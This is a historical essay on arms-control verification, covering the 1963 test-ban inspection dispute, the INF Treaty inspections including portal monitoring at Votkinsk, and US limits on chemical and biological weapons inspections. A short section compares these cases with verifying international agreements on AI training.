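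Kennedy also needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and he wanted a larger majority. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive ban would probably have lacked the votes even if he and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections. In January 1963 Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. In March Romney testified that testing a bomb in an underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 200. Each inspection that Kennedy gave up to win over Khrushchev made the treaty harder to defend against such critics.

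Khrushchev's constraints are harder to establish. Zhukov told Cousins that Khrushchev needed "some results for his policy" of seeking agreements with the West. Wiesner thought internal politics might prevent Khrushchev from accepting more than three inspections, but that he might also be bargaining hard or not want a ban at all. If Khrushchev had told his colleagues that three would satisfy the Americans, it would have been hard for him to ask them for more. Cousins found him angry about the number when they met again in April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*.

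The gap between three and seven inspections was therefore mostly political. Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unexplained, but not what share a government ought to inspect. Until late 1962 the American request had roughly followed their estimates, since eight to ten inspections would cover a fifth of Foster's 40 or 50 events. The reduction to seven had no such basis. When Fedorenko asked how the number of seismic stations would affect the quota, Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship and admitted that political judgements played a part.

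Even if the two sides had agreed on a number, they would still have had to settle what an inspection involved. Dean noticed that the Soviet offer referred to "invitational" inspections, and he could not tell whether a team would have an unquestioned right to visit. Three visits that the host could refuse would have been of little use. Khrushchev also wanted to limit inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that a tremor would be most suspicious where earthquakes are rare.

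They also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search. The scientists of 1958 had expected a team to cover 40 to 80 square miles, or roughly 100 to 200 square kilometres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, and in 1960 the Soviet Union proposed 200 square kilometres. By January 1963 the United States wanted 700 to 800, because with fewer stations nearby it could not locate an event precisely. When it held a test in New Mexico in December 1961, seismologists misplaced the site so badly that it would have been outside a 200-square-kilometre zone. They also estimated the depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have classed the test as an earthquake. But an 800-square-kilometre zone would have let foreign teams fly low and drill within a circle about 32 kilometres across.

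In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner warned that the United States had no clear position on many of these issues. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the quota first and expected the rest to follow easily. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, thought they could not fix a number until they knew what each inspection would involve. They called this an impasse in their joint letter of 15 April 1963, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

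Wiesner proposed a compromise. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote Pacific regions with few military secrets. Kennedy could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and ask for two or three more limited to those regions. Khrushchev would have kept his figure of three, and the Americans would have had a deterrent equal to five or six inspections. Wiesner sent a longer version of the proposal to Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy for the final talks, on 19 June.

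### A treaty without inspectors

When Harriman reached Moscow in July, Khrushchev told him that the Soviet Union would accept no inspections and withdrew its earlier offer of two or three. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, he still wanted a comprehensive ban and would accept black boxes. The negotiators turned instead to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and Britain had proposed the previous August. They agreed the text on 25 July and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It had no verification provisions because each side expected to detect such tests by national technical means.

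The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. America's military chiefs supported it on the condition that the United States continue an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

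Seismologists had meanwhile solved much of the problem that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. They found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. By the early 1970s they could see that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China resembled five-kiloton explosions, whereas Romney had told Congress to expect 100 to 500 such earthquakes a year. Hiding a test in an underground cavity also proved harder than it had seemed. By 1965, an American project to try the method with a charge of only 100 tons had exceeded its $3.2 million budget without starting to build the cavity.

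Three inspections a year would probably have been plenty within a decade. Kennedy could not have known this in 1963, but he and Khrushchev could have agreed on a quota that changed as seismology improved. Dean had told Kuznetsov that the two sides would have to review the ratio of inspections to seismic events in light of scientific evidence.

### The comparison with AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, uses the dispute as a warning to people who design limits on advanced AI. Daley argues that the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. His example is a US–Chinese agreement under which each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat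 would compare these with chip inventories and, if something looked wrong, request managed access, a visit under rules that let the host protect its secrets.

Daley's main claim is that the problems of AI verification can make one another worse, even when one of them is solved. For example, restrictions that protect the host's secrets leave doubt about compliance, while better tools for analysing the data would catch more cheating but also reveal more unrelated information. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand even more access.

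The test-ban talks only partly support Daley's spiral. Research uncovered the cavity method, which helped American opponents of a ban, and each cut in the American figure made the previous figure look arbitrary. But better seismology also helped bring the American request down from 20 inspections to between eight and ten. It did not need to expose Soviet secrets, because seismographs record only ground motion. Records of how a company's chips have been working could reveal much more about its methods, so the spiral is more plausible for AI than it was for nuclear tests.

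Underground tests also sent seismic signals across borders, so the Americans could tell that something had happened and roughly where. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable signal for outsiders to measure. That objection is strongest for agreements about how a model will behave. Outsiders can observe more when an agreement covers large training runs, because data centres and their power supplies are visible. But a busy data centre might be training a banned model or serving ordinary customers, and the two may look alike from outside. Ordinary computing could then be mistaken for banned training, as earthquakes could be mistaken for tests in 1963, and inspectors would again have to choose which cases to visit.

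Missing one violation of an AI agreement could do much more harm than missing one nuclear test. Foster's staff could tolerate a missed test because only a series would have helped the Soviet Union, but one secret training run might give a state the model it wanted. The 1963 quotas gave poor odds of catching a single violation. Those odds improve if the state needs many smaller experiments first, since each gives the other side another chance to notice.

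Negotiators who try to rule out every conceivable form of cheating may end up with no agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay on the lessons of nuclear verification for AI, advises against such worst-case thinking. If the American government had insisted on enough inspections to counter a 300-fold reduction in signals, it would have had to ask for far more than 20.

Daley acknowledges that his comparison is limited, because some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality between the parties, while the leader in AI might expect a lasting monopoly and see no reason to join. Kennedy and Khrushchev could also fall back on banning only the tests that both could already detect. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement covering only data centres large enough for satellites to find. Developers could then move their work to smaller sites, much as the weapons laboratories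 moved their tests underground.

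## How the Soviet Union came to accept inspections, and how they ended

When Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, their government had never let foreign officials inspect military sites on its territory without keeping the right to refuse. By July 1988, American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory. Soviet policy changed mostly in 1986 and 1987, and the resulting inspections continued in one form or another until 2020.

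### The first concessions

On 15 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, proposed that the nuclear powers abolish their nuclear weapons by 2000. He accepted on-site inspection of both the weapons they destroyed and those they only limited. Stalin and Zorin had been willing to let inspectors watch a state destroy its weapons, but not count what it kept. Many Western officials thought the plan was propaganda. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report newer evidence that President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, took it seriously but met strong resistance from the rest of the American government and from NATO allies.

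American scientists gained access to the Soviet Union before American officers did. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that each side's seismologists could set up stations near the other's main nuclear test site. By July an American team was recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk. The stations did much the same job as the black boxes that Kennedy and Khrushchev had argued over. But the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to record. When tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each one. The team had no official standing, because the American government was not a party to the agreement.

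The two governments soon made a similar arrangement. In 1984 the Reagan administration had said that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. According to The Moscow Times (2018), negotiators agreed in 1987 on a Joint Verification Experiment to resolve the question. In 1988 each side's monitors measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty containing the limit finally entered into force in 1990.

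The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 gave its signatories the right to send officers to inspect military activity on each other's territory. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 other European states signed it to reduce the risk that one side might disguise an attack as a military exercise. They promised to announce large exercises 42 days ahead and to invite observers to those with more than 17,000 troops. A state that suspected another of breaking these rules could send four inspectors, and the host had to admit them within 36 hours of the request. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, stresses that the host could not refuse.

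The Soviet Union had never before accepted compulsory challenge inspections on its own territory. The concession was limited, since the host could keep inspectors out of military installations and other restricted areas, and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Harahan counts only five inspections in 1987, one of them by the United States.

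Even this much divided the Soviet leadership. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a history by Robert Service, describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation at the European security talks, argued that inspections would help the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he then had to discuss inspections with the Americans himself.

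### The American retreat

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. Gorbachev had tied any such treaty to limits on American missile defence, but he dropped that condition on 28 February 1987. The United States presented a draft treaty four days later.

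The Soviet Union then began to ask for more inspection than the United States wanted. Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive checks to Shultz in April. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the American plan would let inspectors go only to the gates of a missile factory, while his government would let them inside. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records from both countries, also attributes most of that year's proposals for even more intrusive inspections to the Soviet side. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs. But the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet arms control official, show that Soviet officials had discussed inspecting missile plants among themselves before Reykjavik, when they had no reason to bluff.

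In August Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, made a similar offer in the talks on a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, saying the Soviet Union would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal. The United States had proposed such inspections in 1984, although some of its own agencies had opposed the idea. In October the Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military base on the Volga.

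American officials now had to consider what their demands would mean at home. Their "anytime, anywhere" proposal in the missile talks would have opened any facility that might have had a role in making the banned missiles. Opponents inside the administration called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand to see a breakfast cereal factory. The more serious worry was American factories that made stealth aircraft, radar and other weapons the treaty would not cover. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

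Time reported that some hard-liners had favoured demanding challenge inspections on 24 hours' notice as a way to get the Soviet Union to reject a treaty. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the demand because they feared that the Soviet Union would agree. The United States had missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium and planned to put more in the Netherlands, so Soviet inspectors would have had inspection rights in all five countries.

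On 25 August 1987 the United States gave Soviet negotiators in Geneva a new plan with far fewer inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* quoted officials who said the plan would prevent cheating without giving the Soviet Union an opening for espionage. A State Department spokeswoman denied that it was softer than earlier ones. William Burns, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was franker in 1988, when he told Congress that inspections "anywhere, anytime" would unnecessarily put American security interests at risk.

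The United States also had a better reason to ask for less inspection. The Reykjavik formula would have let each side keep missiles with 100 warheads, so inspectors who found a missile would have had to work out whether it was legal. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles everywhere, which meant that any missile of a banned type found after the deadline for destroying it would be proof of a violation. Reagan could therefore present the American plan as "tailored" to a complete ban, and he called it the most stringent verification regime of any arms control agreement in history. A complete ban made it easier to defend having fewer inspections, but it did not make hidden missiles easier to find. The timing of the American retreat and officials' statements about it suggest that fear of Soviet inspectors mattered more.

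In November 1987, with the limits on missiles already settled, ministers met to resolve the last obstacle, verification. Pavel Palazhchenko, Gorbachev's interpreter, writes in his memoirs, which Coe and Vaynman cite, that the most contentious issue was the United States' wish to exclude some of its own sites from inspection.

### The INF inspections

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988 after the US Senate and the Supreme Soviet had approved it. It required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

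The inspections started from data that each side gave the other on the number and location of its missiles, launchers and support buildings. Each side had to update these figures every six months and, after moving missiles, report the times and routes. The treaty, whose text the Reagan Library (1987) reproduces, provided for five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | What inspectors did | When |
|---|---|---|
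| Baseline | Compared the declared numbers with what was at each base | From 30 to 90 days after the treaty entered into force |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers | Until the last missile was gone |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a base had stopped all work with the banned missiles | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure |
| Short-notice | Checked current and former bases on the list | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five |
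| Portal monitoring | Watched the exits of one factory in each country | Continuously for up to 13 years |

According to Harahan, the baseline inspections gave American teams access to 130 Soviet sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams access to 31 American sites. He estimates that the two countries together had a right to more than 340 inspections in the first year. The United States set up a new military agency for the work and expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

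Each side was allowed 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. If American inspectors had used an annual quota of 20 to visit sites chosen at random from the 130, any one site would have had about a 15 per cent chance of a visit each year, and about a 39 per cent chance of at least one visit in the first three years. A commander who cheated would have had a reasonable chance of escaping inspection for a year or two, but could not have known in which week inspectors would come.

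Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there, and they had 24 hours to inspect it. At a current base, the host told them how many missiles were present and gave them a diagram showing where each one was. The inspectors could post colleagues at the exits and stop any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

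Other rules protected the host. Inspectors could enter only buildings and open only containers large enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment. They could measure a declared missile but not open it. The host had to show that any large covered object was not a banned missile, which it could do by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object. The host's escorts took all the photographs, with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a copy. The host could also reject people on the other side's list of proposed inspectors.

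The largest gap was that inspectors could visit only places on the list. If the Soviet Union had hidden missiles in an undeclared warehouse, the Americans would have had no right to inspect it and would have had to find the missiles with satellites or spies. Officials understood that they could miss some violations, but a hidden force would have been hard to keep useful, because crews could not have practised with the missiles or test-fired them without risking detection by satellite.

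The treaty also made Soviet missiles easier to observe by satellite. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, an intercontinental missile on a mobile launcher that resembled the banned SS-20. For up to three years, the United States could therefore ask the Soviet Union six times a year to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at an SS-25 base and move the missiles into the open. Satellites could then see them without any American visiting the base. Soviet crews had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in place until 12 hours after the request.

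### The sensor at Votkinsk

The SS-25 also caused the hardest technical problem. Soviet workers assembled it at Votkinsk, a closed city, in the same factory that had made the SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. The factory could therefore have shipped banned SS-20s as if they were permitted SS-25s. But if the Americans had opened and examined every missile, they would have learned a great deal about the SS-25, which the treaty did not limit.

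The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so an inspector who could measure it inside a closed canister could tell the missiles apart without learning how they worked.

The treaty let up to 30 Americans live outside the factory and watch its exits day and night, but not enter it. They measured and weighed each vehicle that left, and those too small or too light to carry an SS-20 could drive on. Soviet officials had to say in advance if a larger shipment contained a missile. The inspectors could then pass the wagon through CargoScan, a machine that used X-rays to show the outline of the missile's stages. The two sides agreed how much of the missile the image could cover. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened, in case a technician had found a way to fool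 the machine.

In late 1983, just after the first round of talks collapsed, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, for ways to monitor factory exits. By the time negotiators took up the problem, Sandia had a full-scale demonstration site. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (Toivanen, 2017) concludes that this preparation had an important effect, but only once politics had changed. Harahan writes that Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting inspectors use imaging devices at Votkinsk. If so, the Soviet side had come to see American equipment as a way to protect the SS-25.

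CargoScan began operating almost two years after the treaty entered into force, partly because Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. On 1 March 1990, while they were still objecting over data storage and X-ray safety, a wagon carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. According to a later part of the Federation of American Scientists' history, the Americans watched the wagon until 9 March, when Soviet officials announced that they would move it and send out more wagons without scans. The American commander declared that the Soviet Union had denied his government its treaty rights, and he used one of the eight canister openings he was allowed to look inside. Two more wagons left that day without a scan.

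James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. American and Soviet experts then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month. Both governments wanted the treaty to succeed, and while they argued about the machine, inspectors could still use measuring tapes and have canisters opened.

The United States also accepted portal monitoring, at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its own banned missile, the Pershing II. The plant no longer made the motors, so Soviet inspectors had little to find. The arrangement gave the Soviet Union formally equal rights and a presence in Utah, but much less useful information than the Americans gained at Votkinsk.

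### Why Soviet leaders changed their minds

Economic strain only partly explains why Gorbachev accepted inspections. The Soviet economy had been slowing for years, and the military took a far larger share of it than in the United States, which gave him a reason to want arms agreements. Since the United States would not sign a treaty on mobile missiles without inspections, a leader who wanted to save money had to consider them. But his predecessors had faced much the same economy and refused, and strain cannot explain why Soviet negotiators sometimes offered more inspection than the Americans wanted.

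The American missiles gave Soviet leaders another incentive. They believed that the Pershing II missiles in West Germany could strike Moscow within minutes, and the INF Treaty removed those missiles. That made a treaty worth more to Gorbachev than it would have been to Brezhnev in 1980, before the missiles arrived. This incentive does not explain the Stockholm agreement, which removed no weapons.

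The evidence is strongest for a change in how the leadership judged secrecy. By 1986 several Soviet agencies had concluded that earlier fears of inspection were exaggerated, and Shevardnadze was openly telling the generals that the American demands were harmless enough. Akhromeev's objection in the Politburo supports this view, because he feared embarrassment. Shevardnadze's memoir gives the same motive for the old refusals. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections could help Gorbachev supervise his own military and its factories, which were used to hiding waste from the government as well as from foreigners. Some of this testimony comes from people who won the argument and had reason to make their opponents look foolish, but it agrees with what the government did. The government accepted inspections in Europe within weeks of the Politburo debate and began to prepare inspection proposals for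 missile factories that autumn.

Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in January 1986, three months before the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April. The disaster is often described as a turning point, but it could only have strengthened a policy he had already announced. The government at first said almost nothing while radioactive material drifted over Europe, and the disaster weakened the case for secrecy at home and abroad. The agreement on seismic stations followed a month after the explosion.

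Trust between the leaders probably mattered less than their later speeches suggest. When the Politburo overruled Akhromeev, Reagan and Gorbachev had met only once, in Geneva in 1985. The trust seems to have come largely from the inspections. At the opening of the American compound in Votkinsk in June 1989, which the Federation of American Scientists has described, Ambassador Jack Matlock said that carrying out one treaty conscientiously breeds trust that helps to resolve other questions. That trust may have helped later agreements, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which also sent inspectors to missile bases.

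The Soviet Union agreed to inspections in principle ten months before the United States narrowed its demands, so the narrower demands cannot explain why it accepted them. They did make the treaty acceptable to the American government, and they gave Soviet generals less to complain about. This fits Coe and Vaynman's reading, in which both governments came to see the inspections as a mild threat to their security. But it leaves open how much of the Soviet change came from a new assessment of risk and how much from a new leader's willingness to override the people who had made the old one.

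### How the inspections ended

The INF Treaty had no expiry date. Its inspections were time-limited and ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty entered into force, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The Americans stayed at the Votkinsk factory because START also gave them a right to monitor it, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. They left when START expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, did not include portal monitoring.

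From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it called the SSC-8. According to Russia Matters, the State Department repeated the finding every year through 2017, while Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The old inspections might not have caught the missile, because the 1987 lists covered bases for other weapons and the monitors at Votkinsk watched a ballistic missile factory. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile to foreign military attachés. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it.

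Donald Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. His government gave the required six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In *No Losers*, Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that Russia may have come to think the balance of forces had moved against it since 1987. Inspections could not have solved that problem, although they might have exposed the violation earlier.

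New START limited each side's long-range nuclear weapons and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The United States and Russia had carried out more than 300 when they suspended the visits in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The pause made a later refusal easier, because Russia did not have to expel anyone or cancel a visit already under way.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused an American request to resume inspections. In the opinion article *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, Ritter, a former American inspector at Votkinsk, describes the refusal as a response to President Biden's call for new arms control talks. Russia itself complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so only the Americans would benefit from resuming inspections.

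In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that NATO had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The Soviet Union had long objected that inspectors would find targets, and the objection was harder to dismiss now that Ukrainian drones had struck one of the bases. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and cancelling the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but the Americans now had to check this mainly by satellite, as they had in the 1970s.

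New START allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not restore inspections. Before the expiry, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that nuclear competition would be unconstrained for the first time since 1972. It proposed a successor treaty that would use "cooperative technical means" instead of visits. The INF Treaty had used a similar method, requiring Soviet crews to open the roofs of their missile shelters so that American satellites could see inside.

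## American limits on inspections of American sites

In 1987 the United States cut back its own plan for missile inspections once it seemed likely that Soviet inspectors would come to American factories. Over the next two decades it also limited inspections of its territory for chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear material. Each time, American officials wanted effective checks on other countries, but someone at home objected to what foreign inspectors might see.

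### The Chemical Weapons Convention

On 18 April 1984 George Bush, then vice president, presented an American draft of a chemical weapons ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva. He demanded inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The draft itself was narrower, and referred to unimpeded access to any location that a state's government controlled, according to an article from the U.S. Army. Because the Soviet government controlled nearly all industry in its country, this wording would have opened Soviet chemical plants to inspection but left out most American ones, which were private.

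A Soviet publication in the Marxists Internet Archive called the draft a ploy to prevent progress. The accusation was plausible, since the United States had sometimes proposed inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that other governments were also less enthusiastic than the United States about such sweeping inspections.

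After the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987, the United States had to decide whether it could accept them too. On 15 July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing weaker rules, which gave the host more control over what inspectors saw. American officials wanted to protect military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. France and Canada led the opposition, with the support of most developed countries, while China and most developing countries wanted rules that favored the host even more. Elisa Harris, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States was losing its chance to inspect sites in the Third World.

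Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. They kept challenge inspections, which the host cannot refuse, but added managed access to protect the host's secrets. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. These measures suit chemical weapons because inspectors can still look for a tank of nerve agent when the computers are off. They would be harder to apply in a data centre, where inspectors have come to examine the computers themselves.

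The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explained that the Chemical Weapons Convention opened both military and commercial sites to inspectors. Conservative opponents stressed the cost to business. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that even a farm business using certain fertilisers or pesticides might have to admit inspectors. But the large chemical manufacturers supported the convention. They had helped to write its confidentiality rules, and it restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join.

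The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 with 28 conditions. One barred sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Another required the government to get a warrant if the owner of a site refused to let inspectors in. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* put both rules into law.

Under the act, the government must first ask the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government can then get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the site is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion might not be enough. The warrant requirement protects the constitutional right against unreasonable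 searches, and the convention allows for such constitutional obligations, so the two do not necessarily conflict. A private AI company could insist on the same protection.

An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so companies need not fear that a visit will expose unrelated offences. Inspectors may not examine research, patent, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. A company that loses trade secrets can sue the US government, which must disprove the claim once the company has presented a basic case. The act also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on inspectors whose leaks cost the US government money in court, and for at least five years on governments that knowingly helped them.

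The act's national security exception is harder to reconcile with the convention. Under the U.S. Code, the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. He must act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the exception does not require him to convince anyone outside the government. Refusing a challenge inspection on these grounds after the convention's Executive Council had allowed it to proceed would be legal under American law but would violate the treaty.

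The ban on exporting samples also weakens inspections. The organisation that runs the convention uses laboratories in several countries so that no single government controls the results. Samples taken in the United States must be tested there, so other governments might doubt the results, as American officials would doubt a Russian laboratory's analysis of a Russian sample. Arms control specialists in Washington warned that other parties would copy the American exemptions. No party had requested a challenge inspection by June 2026, so no president had needed to decide whether to refuse one.

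### The biological weapons protocol

In 1995 members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, which the convention lacked. The final draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites, made "clarification visits" to resolve questions about a declaration, and investigated suspected violations.

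Biology is hard to inspect because the amount of an agent a state holds today is a poor guide to how much it could have tomorrow. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, Brown's presentation for the US Commerce Department, contrasts biology with chemistry, where inspectors can check whether a plant handles more than a set quantity, such as 100 kilograms or 30 tonnes. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can double every 15 minutes. With enough nutrients, a laboratory could in principle grow one cell into about a kilogram in fifty doublings, which would take about twelve and a half hours.

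American tests of inspections were discouraging. Zelicoff's *An Impractical Protocol* describes mock inspections at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites between 1994 and 1996, carried out by inspectors who did not know the sites beforehand. Zelicoff was a US delegate to the talks and worked at Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons laboratory that had designed the monitoring equipment for Votkinsk. In the tests, only investigations of an alleged use of biological weapons could reliably confirm or rule out a violation. After general visits to lawful facilities, the teams had less confidence in those facilities than before, partly because vaccine production looks much like weapons production and laboratories keep poor records of their organisms.

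Other governments reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations, and in every case they concluded that such visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect confidential information. Rosenberg cites these trials in *Allergic Reaction*, an article defending the protocol, and complains that the United States submitted no official reports of its own. Zelicoff concedes that an official on the National Security Council held back the American results until late in the talks. Both sets of tests came from governments with a position to defend. The American tests set a harder standard, since they were meant to determine whether visits could settle if a site was breaking the rules. But governments that had not seen the results could hardly be expected to accept them.

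Drug and biotechnology companies were the most vocal domestic opponents of visits. Seachrist reported in BioWorld Today that three trade associations wrote to the Clinton administration in July 1998 to protest against its proposal for clarification visits, which they called a "low-hurdle challenge inspection". The companies feared that a visit might bring the bad publicity of an accusation and let a knowledgeable inspector learn how they made their products. They also doubted that visits would catch violators, because a plant with advance warning could flush its tanks with bleach. They preferred extensive declarations, with inspections only after a tribunal had found good reason to suspect a violation.

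The drug companies' distrust went back to 1994, when Russian officials visited a Pfizer site in Indiana under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the State Department handled the visit badly. Industry did not reject all inspections, however. In a joint paper, the Federation of American Scientists and PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, agreed that managed access should apply to every visit, but disagreed about whether visits not prompted by an accusation were worth the risk.

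On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the biological weapons protocol "even with changes". The State Department's International Information Programs published his explanation in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”* (2001). He argued that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that no list of them would stay accurate. Any list would therefore be an almost random sample, he said, and inspectors would visit a random sample of the places on it, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. American analysts had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

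Mahley added that the United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country at the talks, and so had the most to lose. Visits could also expose trade secrets, because a competitor might learn what it needed from the capacity or layout of a production line. A company that used the protocol's protections to hide this information might look guilty. In the American trial visit that Brown describes, the visiting team learned a limited amount of proprietary information and became more suspicious of areas it could not enter, even though the host offered alternatives.

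Rosenberg replied that the United States had caused many of the weaknesses it now complained about. American negotiators had insisted on loopholes in the declaration of biodefence sites and opposed declaring any production plants except vaccine plants. They had obtained a ban on sampling during visits and given the host control over access. They had also changed the purpose of the random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations". In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress he was confident that American facilities would be able to protect their information by the time a protocol was in place.

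Rosenberg persuasively answers the criticism of gaps in the declarations, which the United States helped create, but she does not answer Mahley's claim that stronger inspections would also fail. Her better argument is that the protocol did not need to catch every cheat. A state would prefer to hide a weapons programme in an ordinary commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If that plant might be visited, the state would have to build a secret one, which intelligence agencies might find. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, argued in November 2001 that the protocol would instead give cheats a "safe harbor" by letting them claim approval. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, thought this unlikely because a cheat that joined would run a greater risk of exposure.

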